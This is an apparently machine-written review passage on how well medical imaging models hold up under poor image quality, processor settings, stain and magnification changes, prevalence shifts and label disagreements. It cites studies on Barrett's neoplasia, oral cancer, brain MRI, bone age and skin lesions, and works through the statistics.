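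The baseline was a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained on about 1,000 still images taken by experts (1,011 in the abstract, 1,102 in the methods section). The team made three changes, first separately and then all together: pretraining the network on GastroNet-5M, switching to a design based mostly on transformers, and replacing the still images with about 12,000 video frames of varied quality from the same patients. The table gives AUC as a percentage, averaged over five training runs.

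| System | High quality | Moderate | Low | Drop from high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83 | 80 | 71 | 12 |
| Endoscopic pretraining alone | 95 | 89 | 76 | 19 |
| Transformer-based design alone | 84 | 78 | 64 | 20 |
| Varied video frames alone | 87 | 85 | 76 | 11 |
| All three changes | 92 | 93 | 84 or 85 | 7 or 8 |

The last system scored 84 on low-quality frames according to the abstract and 85 according to the results section, both far above the baseline's 71.

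The baseline's sensitivity fell much more than its AUC, from 85% on high-quality frames (about 52 of the 61 patients with neoplasia) to 47% on low-quality ones (about 29). Its specificity rose from 67% to 83%. Jong and colleagues speculate that the system treated blur and poor lighting as signs of healthy tissue, because neither is typical of neoplasia and the system had not been trained on such images.

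Part of this loss comes from the threshold. If the system's scores for diseased and healthy frames are normally distributed with the same spread, lowering the threshold until specificity returned to 67% would raise sensitivity on the low-quality frames to about 67%. Roughly half of the 38-point fall would then be a shift in scores, like the one a new scanner can cause, and the rest would be a real loss of the ability to tell diseased frames from healthy ones. A hospital could correct for this shift with a new threshold only if all its images were equally poor, but in practice image quality changes during a procedure.

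### Better by level, worse by drop

Endoscopic pretraining raised AUC on low-quality frames from the baseline's 71% to 76%, but widened the drop from 12 points to 19. The AUC on low-quality frames matters more to a hospital than the size of the drop. The transformer-based design had a lower AUC on these frames than the baseline and a larger drop. Training on varied video frames matched endoscopic pretraining's AUC on low-quality frames and had the smallest drop of the three single changes.

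The evidence that pretraining improves performance on low-quality frames is weak. Across the five training runs, the gain in AUC from 71% to 76% was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The pretrained model's drop in AUC was significantly larger than the baseline's (p = 0.04), although the paper's discussion calls the two comparable. These p-values account only for variation between training runs, not for chance in which patients were selected. With 117 patients, the margin of error around an AUC of 71% is about 9 points either way, though comparisons between systems on the same frames are more precise.

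The wider drop is also less damning than it looks, because a system with a higher AUC has more to lose. Suppose that poor quality reduces the system to guessing on a share h of the diseased frames and changes nothing else. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so if A is the AUC on good frames, the drop is

h × (A − 0.5)

The baseline's drop of 12 points from 83% implies that h is about 0.36. With the same h, the pretrained system would drop by about 16 points, so its higher starting accuracy could explain most of the difference between its 19-point drop and the baseline's 12. The transformer-based design would drop by about 12 points, far less than the 20 it lost, so it has a real weakness. The lesions cannot have been invisible in 36% of the diseased frames, because the system with all three changes reached 84% or 85% on them.

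### Why simulated and real damage led to different verdicts

On simulated damage, newer designs and endoscopic pretraining reduced the drop. On real frames, each increased it when used alone. Part of this disagreement disappears when the two are used together. The 7.7% figure from Jaspers and colleagues is for both changes together, and Jong and colleagues also report that the combination was more robust on real frames than either change alone. The simulated results may therefore have been correct for the complete system, even if they would have misled a developer who could make only one of the changes.

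A shortage of training data probably explains much of the transformer's poor result. Transformers tend to need more data than convolutional networks, and this one had only about 1,000 images of Barrett's oesophagus. *Will Transformers change gastrointestinal endoscopic image analysis?* compared the two types after training on 10,208 images. The transformers were as resistant to common corruptions as the convolutional networks, and generalised as well or slightly better, including on two external test sets. The corruption and external results agree, but the two types performed so similarly that there was little difference to predict.

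The explanation that matters most for the third premise, that simulated changes resemble real ones, is that the defects themselves differ. Mucus can cover a lesion, and a poorly inflated oesophagus can hide it in a fold, but blurring or darkening an image does neither. Jong and colleagues added simulated motion blur, defocus and lighting changes to the training images, but this did not make the system much more robust to the real frames. Training on video frames did help, and the trend was similar when the team used no more frames than there were still images, so variety seems to have mattered more than quantity. This is good evidence that the simulated changes left out something important, but only indirect evidence about corruption scores, because it comes from training rather than from comparing models.

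The low-quality frames may also have been worse than most of the simulated images. The networks that Caetano and colleagues tested lost 4.6 points of AUC on average. The baseline in the video study lost 3 points on moderate-quality frames and 12 on low-quality ones, so the simulated test looks closer to the moderate frames. This comparison is rough because the networks and patients were different. Even a well-calibrated simulation can understate the loss on frames that a researcher picked for their poor quality.

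### A change that software can copy closely

Endoscopy processors sharpen the image and adjust its contrast before the doctor sees it. Hospital technicians often choose the setting, and many doctors don't know which one is in use. Because the processor makes these changes in software, other software can imitate them much more closely than it can imitate mucus.

In *Impact of standard enhancement settings of endoscopy systems*, Jong, Kusters and colleagues (2025) used a tool built to reproduce 16 settings of an Olympus processor. They trained one system to detect Barrett's neoplasia and another to classify colon polyps, then tested each on the same images at every setting.

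| System | Training changes | Sensitivity across settings | Specificity across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett's neoplasia | Standard | 83–92% | 84–91% |
| Barrett's neoplasia | Processor settings | 89–91% | 90–91% |
| Colon polyps | Standard | 78–85% | 45–63% |
| Colon polyps | Processor settings | 78–80% | 55–63% |

Standard data augmentation already included changes to blur, sharpness, contrast and colour, yet sensitivity for Barrett's neoplasia still varied by 9 points. Training on the processor's settings reduced this variation to 2 points. As in the studies of photographs, simulated changes helped most when they closely matched the change in the test.

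The result is limited because the same tool produced both the new training images and the test images. The tool's output looks almost identical to real processor images, but the team did not test the retrained systems on images recorded at other hospitals with those settings, so the study covers only simulated changes.

The settings may also matter more in practice than these ranges suggest. When the team trained the Barrett's system only on images with the strongest version of one enhancement type, its sensitivity ranged from 66% to 89% across the settings. A corruption benchmark using each processor's actual settings would be a sensible test for developers and would need no new patients.

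### Later tests of the Barrett's system

The group's full-scale detection system shows whether the pattern in the small experiment holds with more training data. *A deep learning system for detection of early Barrett's neoplasia* (2023) introduced the first version, CADe 1.0, which was pretrained on GastroNet images and then trained on 14,046 images from 15 centres. *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett’s neoplasia* (Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a successor, CADe 2.0, which combines self-supervised pretraining, a partly transformer-based design, video frames and processor settings, among other changes. The test again used matched frames, with 396 at each level of quality, from 122 patients.

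| Frame quality | CADe 1.0: AUC | CADe 1.0: sensitivity | CADe 2.0: AUC | CADe 2.0: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 92% | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| Moderate | 79% | 75% | 90% | 82% |
| Low | 75% | 61% | 89% | 78% |

CADe 1.0 resembles the pretrained system in the smaller study because it combined endoscopic pretraining with expert images. It also did very well on good frames and then lost 16.5 points of AUC as image quality fell, so the large drop was not due only to a lack of training images. CADe 2.0 lost only about 6 points. The two versions found almost the same share of neoplastic images on high-quality frames, so a developer who looked only at those frames would have missed most of the improvement in sensitivity. The team changed several things at once, so the comparison does not show which of them helped.

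All these results concern real images of poorer quality, but none of the images come from an ordinary community hospital. The videos came from the consortium's own specialist centres, where experts used Olympus equipment. Jong and colleagues call their frames a "surrogate for community-based data" and explain that neoplasia is too rare in community hospitals for them to collect enough cases easily. A less experienced doctor may also miss the right part of the oesophagus, and testing only on frames that show the lesion cannot capture that error.

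The RARE25 challenge came closer to testing systems on images from new hospitals. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, gave competitors 3,095 training images from two Dutch centres and tested 11 systems on more than 26,000 hidden images. The test and validation images came from 12 centres, at least ten of which supplied no images to the public training set. The winning system reached an AUC of 0.92 on the test images.

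Endoscopic pretraining had no clear advantage in the challenge. The winner combined networks pretrained on GastroNet-5M with general ones, but the runner-up used only networks pretrained on everyday photographs and reported that GastroNet models had done worse in its experiments. Another team found that GastroNet models did better. The systems differed in many other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of pretraining. Still, they support endoscopic pretraining less than the results on simulated damage did, where the three networks pretrained on GastroNet-5M took the top three places.

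The runner-up's AUC also fell, from an average of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images to 0.771 on a separate development set. Poorer image quality, which is what a corruption score tests, is unlikely to explain this fall, because the images had probably got better. The training images came from routine care, and some had compression artefacts from the removal of patient details. Experts had taken some of the validation and test images under a standard protocol, and the test images had no such artefacts.

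The challenge report gives no corruption scores for the 11 systems. Scores calculated from corrupted copies of the training centres' images could be compared directly with results at new hospitals, though with 11 systems a correlation would have to exceed 0.60 to be statistically significant. A prospective trial under way at four NHS trusts in Britain could provide another kind of evidence, but *Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett’s Esophagus*, a 2026 review, reports that it has no results yet.

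In the meantime, doctors may be able to prevent some of these failures during the procedure. *The development and ex vivo evaluation of a computer-aided quality control system* presents the same consortium's software for checking whether the lining is clean, the oesophagus is expanded and the image is clear. The software gives feedback in real time, while the doctor can still rinse or inflate the oesophagus and look again.

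## Failures that altering the image does not reproduce

The fourth premise is that cross-site failures come mainly from image acquisition, which software can try to imitate. Nobody seems to have counted real failures by cause, so the best evidence comes from individual cases in which a model passed a simulated test but failed on real images from elsewhere, or failed the simulation but did well on an outside dataset.

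### Oral cancer slides in five artificial stains

Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, trained networks to distinguish a common mouth cancer from normal tissue. They used 1,224 microscope images from 230 patients in India, taken at 100× and 400× magnification. Rahman, Mahanta and colleagues (2020) describe these images in *Histopathological imaging database for oral cancer analysis*. Hua and Zhou divided the images into five artificial centres. They left one centre in its original colours and made the others pale, dark, rich in eosin or rich in haematoxylin, applying the same change to every image within a centre.

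One study trained networks on four of five centres and tested them on the fifth, using each of ten training methods. Average AUC ranged from 86.5% to 90.6%, and ordinary training reached 89.4%. The study's own method, SICA, scored highest. It trains a network to give the same answer for two differently stained versions of an image.

The external test used ORCHID, a collection from other institutions and microscopes, with 1,264 test images from 150 patients.

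| Training method | AUC, validation images | AUC, ORCHID | Sensitivity, ORCHID | Specificity, ORCHID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 58.0% | 76% | 31% |
| SICA | 94.5% | 50.2% | 67% | 35% |

Both sets of networks labelled most of the normal tissue as cancer. Hua and Zhou write that every method fell to chance level, but their results table lists only these two. The standard deviation of AUC across three training runs was about 8 points, so the difference between the methods could easily be random variation. A third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 87–90%, but random guessing would score about 87% because 87% of the ORCHID images show cancer.

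Hua and Zhou conclude that a simulated staining benchmark "must not be read as an estimate of deployment performance". Their results support this, since AUC was more than 30 points lower on ORCHID than on the artificial centres.

### Was magnification the cause?

Hua and Zhou attribute the failure more to the scale of the images than to the stain. The ORCHID images are magnified 1000×, according to *Efficient deep learning models for oral squamous cell carcinoma classification*. The networks receive every image at the same size in pixels, so a cell nucleus in an ORCHID image looks roughly twice as large as one in the 400× training images. Recolouring cannot reproduce this difference in size, even with stains measured in real laboratories.

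Their main evidence is a separate experiment in which they trained networks on one magnification and tested them on the other. Average AUC was only 55–66% for all ten methods, although the images came from the same slide collection and camera. A change of scale can therefore cause a failure this large. But these networks had trained on only one magnification, whereas those tested on ORCHID had trained on both and might have performed better on a third.

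The team also cropped each ORCHID image to the central 40% of its width, and AUC stayed between 51% and 53%. This is weak evidence about scale, because cropping enlarges the tissue even further. Cropping the 400× *training* images in the same way would be more informative, because they would then show about the same width of tissue as a 1000× image. If networks retrained on those crops did well on ORCHID, scale would be the likely cause of the failure.

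Until someone tries this, other explanations remain possible. ORCHID's normal tissue came from a different population and was prepared differently, and its staining, section thickness and camera also differ. Hua and Zhou mention the high share of cancer images as well, but this alone cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC does not depend on how common the disease is.

If they are right about scale, the failure is not evidence against the fourth premise, because magnification is part of acquisition and software can imitate it by resizing images. The recoloured centres gave false reassurance because they did not include changes in magnification.

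The recoloured centres were more useful for ranking the training methods. Four of the ten methods become identical when there is only one training magnification, which leaves seven distinct methods. Across these seven, AUC on the recoloured centres had a rank correlation of 0.79 with AUC across magnifications, although AUC across magnifications was 24 to 31 points lower. The order of two pretrained networks, however, was reversed. On the recoloured centres, Phikon, which was pretrained on pathology slides, scored higher than a network of the same size pretrained on everyday photographs (87.9% against 85.4%). Across magnifications it scored lower (57.3% against 67.2%), but its results there varied widely, so the reversal is uncertain.

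### A simulated skull in brain MRI

A simulation can also include the right fault but make it too mild. In *Simulated MRI Artifacts*, Wang, Noll and colleagues (2022) tested how seven simulated faults affected a network that outlines brain tumours. One was a failure of skull stripping, the step in which software removes the skull from a scan before analysis. They report that such failures had caused errors when they used tumour-outlining programs from a public competition on an internal dataset.

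The skull had already been removed from the public test scans, so the team represented it with a bright band drawn around the brain. The table gives the average Dice score (overlap with the correct outline) for the strongest version of this fault and for two others.

| Condition | High-grade tumours | Low-grade tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scans | 0.907 | 0.868 |
| Entire artificial skull left in | 0.890 | 0.832 |
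| Uneven brightness | 0.768 | 0.663 |
| FLAIR scan replaced by a T1 scan | 0.492 | 0.218 |

The scores hardly fell even when Wang and colleagues added the whole artificial skull. They think it was too simple and suggest leaving in parts of a real skull instead. Their simulation only added skull, so it omitted what may be the worst version of the fault, in which skull-stripping software mistakes a tumour for skull and removes it. This is weak evidence of a false pass because the earlier errors involved other programs and the paper gives no figures for them.

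The most damaging fault was giving the network an undamaged scan of the wrong type. Hospitals name their scans inconsistently, so software that searches for the word "FLAIR" may select a scan called "Ax T1 Flair", which is a different type. This fault is easy to simulate in software, but a benchmark made only of noise, blur and colour changes would miss it.

### A bone-age model that passed the external test

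The opposite disagreement occurred with a model that estimates bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity, from X-rays of children's hands. Doctors compare bone age with a child's actual age to detect delayed or advanced development. The company 16Bit built the model, which won a 2017 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

*Generalizability and Bias in a Deep Learning Pediatric Bone Age Prediction Model* (Beheshtian, Putman and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on 1,202 images from an external collection, the Digital Hand Atlas. The average error was 6.9 months, practically the same as the 6.8 months on 1,425 images from the competition, so the model generalized well by this measure.

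The same group then altered the images and reported that many simple changes significantly increased the error, including rotation, inverted pixels (black becomes white) and changes in brightness or contrast (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2024, *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*). According to *Stress testing deep learning models*, a summary of the study, 15 of the 21 changes did so. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), which covers an earlier presentation of the work, reports that turning the external images upside down raised the average error to 45.2 months.

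### False alarm or hidden fault?

The stress test may have raised a false alarm, because technicians normally position hands in a standard way and viewing software can correct an upside-down or inverted image before the model receives it. According to AuntMinnie's coverage of the presentation, a 16Bit representative asked how often such changes occur in practice. Santomartino conceded that some were extreme, but replied that rotated and oversaturated images are not uncommon in clinics and that milder changes also affected diagnoses.

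Even a large change in real images can be harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) measured how far tissue images from two outside sites differed from those of the original site. The differences were large at both outside sites, but the model's AUC fell substantially at only one. An alarm based only on image differences would have been false at the other.

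Alternatively, the model may have a real fault that the external images could not reveal. Both bone-age datasets were carefully curated, so they may have contained few or no badly oriented images, and a small number would hardly affect the average error. If 1% of the external images had been upside down, the average error would have been about 7.3 months instead of 6.9, even though the model would have been wrong by almost four years for those children.

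The two readings differ mainly on how often such images reach the model. A hospital could measure this without bone-age labels by counting the upside-down, inverted and overexposed hand X-rays in a month of its own records. If it found any, an automatic orientation check might be enough to prevent those errors.

Developers can also train a model to handle altered images. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a bone-age model with an average error of 5.6 months on validation images altered in the same way as its training images. This result suggests that sensitivity to such alterations is avoidable, but it doesn't measure performance at a new hospital.

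### Repeated photographs of the same skin lesion

*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) gives some support to the hidden-fault reading. The team trained networks to tell melanoma from harmless moles about as well as dermatologists do, then rotated and flipped test images and changed their brightness and contrast. These changes led to wrong predictions for 6.5–22% of lesions, depending on the dataset, although training had included the same kinds of change.

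For many lesions, one of the datasets also contained several real photographs, taken during a single visit from different angles or at different magnifications. Predictions were inconsistent across these photographs for 24 of 79 lesions (30%), compared with 16 of 101 (16%) under the artificial changes. If anything, ordinary photography caused more inconsistency than the artificial changes, even though the patient, disease and clinic stayed the same.

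Some of the training images came from the same medical centre as the test images, so this was not a test at a new hospital. Young and colleagues don't report whether the lesions that failed one test tended to fail the other. The artificial changes shifted the predicted probability by a median of only 1.4 percentage points, so many of the inconsistent lesions were probably close to the decision threshold, where even a small change can alter the result. An upside-down hand is a much more drastic change, so these results are better evidence about mild alterations than about extreme ones.

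### The same images at a different prevalence

Some failures occur without any change in the images. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two hospitals, but the disease is one-tenth as common at the second. The table shows the model's results for 1,000 patients at each hospital.

| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
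| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 50% | 8% |

The last row is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

where p is the prevalence. At the first hospital, half of the flagged patients have the disease, and at the second only about one in twelve. Accuracy is 90% at both, and AUC need not change either, so neither would warn the second hospital that most of its alarms are false. To bring PPV back to 50% there at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%.

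Prevalence can change with the season or with how a hospital selects patients for a test, as Jaspers and colleagues note in their report on the RARE25 challenge. It can also rise suddenly. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* gives the example of a model trained when a disease is rare and then used during an outbreak.

If only the prevalence has changed, correcting a model's probabilities is simple:

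new odds = old odds × (new disease odds / old disease odds)

For example, a model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients might give a patient a 90% probability of disease, or odds of 9 to 1. At a hospital where 1% of patients have the disease, the disease odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. The hospital needs only an estimate of its own prevalence to make this correction, but the correction assumes that the disease looks the same at both hospitals.

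### Different patients

Disease often looks different from one hospital to another because patients arrive at different stages. Suppose a model detects 95% of advanced tumours and 60% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 88% at a hospital where 80% of the tumours are advanced and 67% at one where 20% are. Blurring the first hospital's images would not reveal this 21-point difference, but reporting sensitivity separately for each stage would.

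Beheshtian and colleagues found that the bone-age model's error in the external collection varied significantly with children's age and sexual maturity, which the average error does not show. A clinic with a different mix of children could therefore see a different average error. They also found that 194 of the 1,202 predictions (16%) would have changed the diagnosis. It is unclear whether this share was higher than on the competition images, because those came without the children's actual ages.

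New patients can also have diseases that were absent from the model's training data. Young and colleagues gave their skin cancer model images of two other conditions, actinic and seborrhoeic keratosis. Its confidence that these were melanoma was similar to its confidence for actual melanomas. A corruption test that only alters images of melanomas and moles could not reveal this failure.

### Different labels

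Hospitals may also disagree about what counts as disease. If a second hospital's radiologists would label 10% of images differently, a model that reproduced the first hospital's labels perfectly would be only 90% accurate there.

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) make the strongest claim that labels matter more than images. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, they tested chest X-ray models across several public datasets and concluded that a shift in the labels, not in the images, caused the poor generalisation. Some of the models agreed with one another but still performed badly. They may have learned the same definition of a disease while the new dataset used a different one, or they may have shared a mistake.

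The result contradicts the fourth premise, at least for chest X-rays. It may not apply to other kinds of imaging, and the studies that scanned the same slides on several scanners show that acquisition alone can change a model's classifications. The term "label shift" is ambiguous. *Domain generalization in deep learning-based mass detection in mammography* (2022) uses it for variation in experts' annotations, whereas *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* uses it for a change in prevalence. A hospital can correct for a change in prevalence with the formula above, but it has to review cases to settle a disagreement over definitions.

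Labelling errors can distort a simulated benchmark too. Hua and Zhou found that 14 images in their public collection appeared twice, once labelled normal and once labelled cancer. Removing these pairs and controlling for near-duplicates raised AUC by about 1.5 points for both ordinary training and SICA, which is more than SICA's original lead of 1.15 points.

### Shortcuts and mixed causes

Acquisition and patient mix can also combine to cause a failure, as when a pathology model uses a hospital's signature as a shortcut to the diagnosis. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* describes similar risks in radiography. Models can learn to use features unrelated to disease to recognise which dataset an X-ray came from, and MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, contains a disproportionate number of intensive-care patients.

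The artificial stains could not test for this kind of shortcut because Hua and Zhou recoloured cancerous and normal tissue in the same way, so that colour would not reveal the diagnosis. This made the comparison of training methods fairer, but it left out the link between site and disease that makes a shortcut possible. A test for shortcuts would recolour mainly the cancer images in the training data and reverse the pattern in the test data, so that a model relying on colour would fail badly.

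*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists changes in scanner, prevalence and population for a single retinal test, which uses one public collection for training and two others for testing. A drop in accuracy on that test could therefore come from any of these changes.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a way to divide up such a drop, using models that outline lesions in brain scans. It separates changes in acquisition from changes in annotation with Shapley values, which average a cause's effect over the possible orders in which the causes could be introduced. As an invented example, suppose the Dice score falls by 0.10 when only acquisition changes, by 0.04 when only annotation changes and by 0.20 when both do:

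acquisition = ½ × [0.10 + (0.20 − 0.04)] = 0.13

annotation = ½ × [0.04 + (0.20 − 0.10)] = 0.07

The two shares add up to the full drop of 0.20. Calculating them requires results for each change on its own. Radiologists from each hospital could provide these by outlining lesions on the other's scans as well as their own. The patients would still differ between hospitals, so the effect of that difference would be counted under acquisition unless some patients had scans at both.
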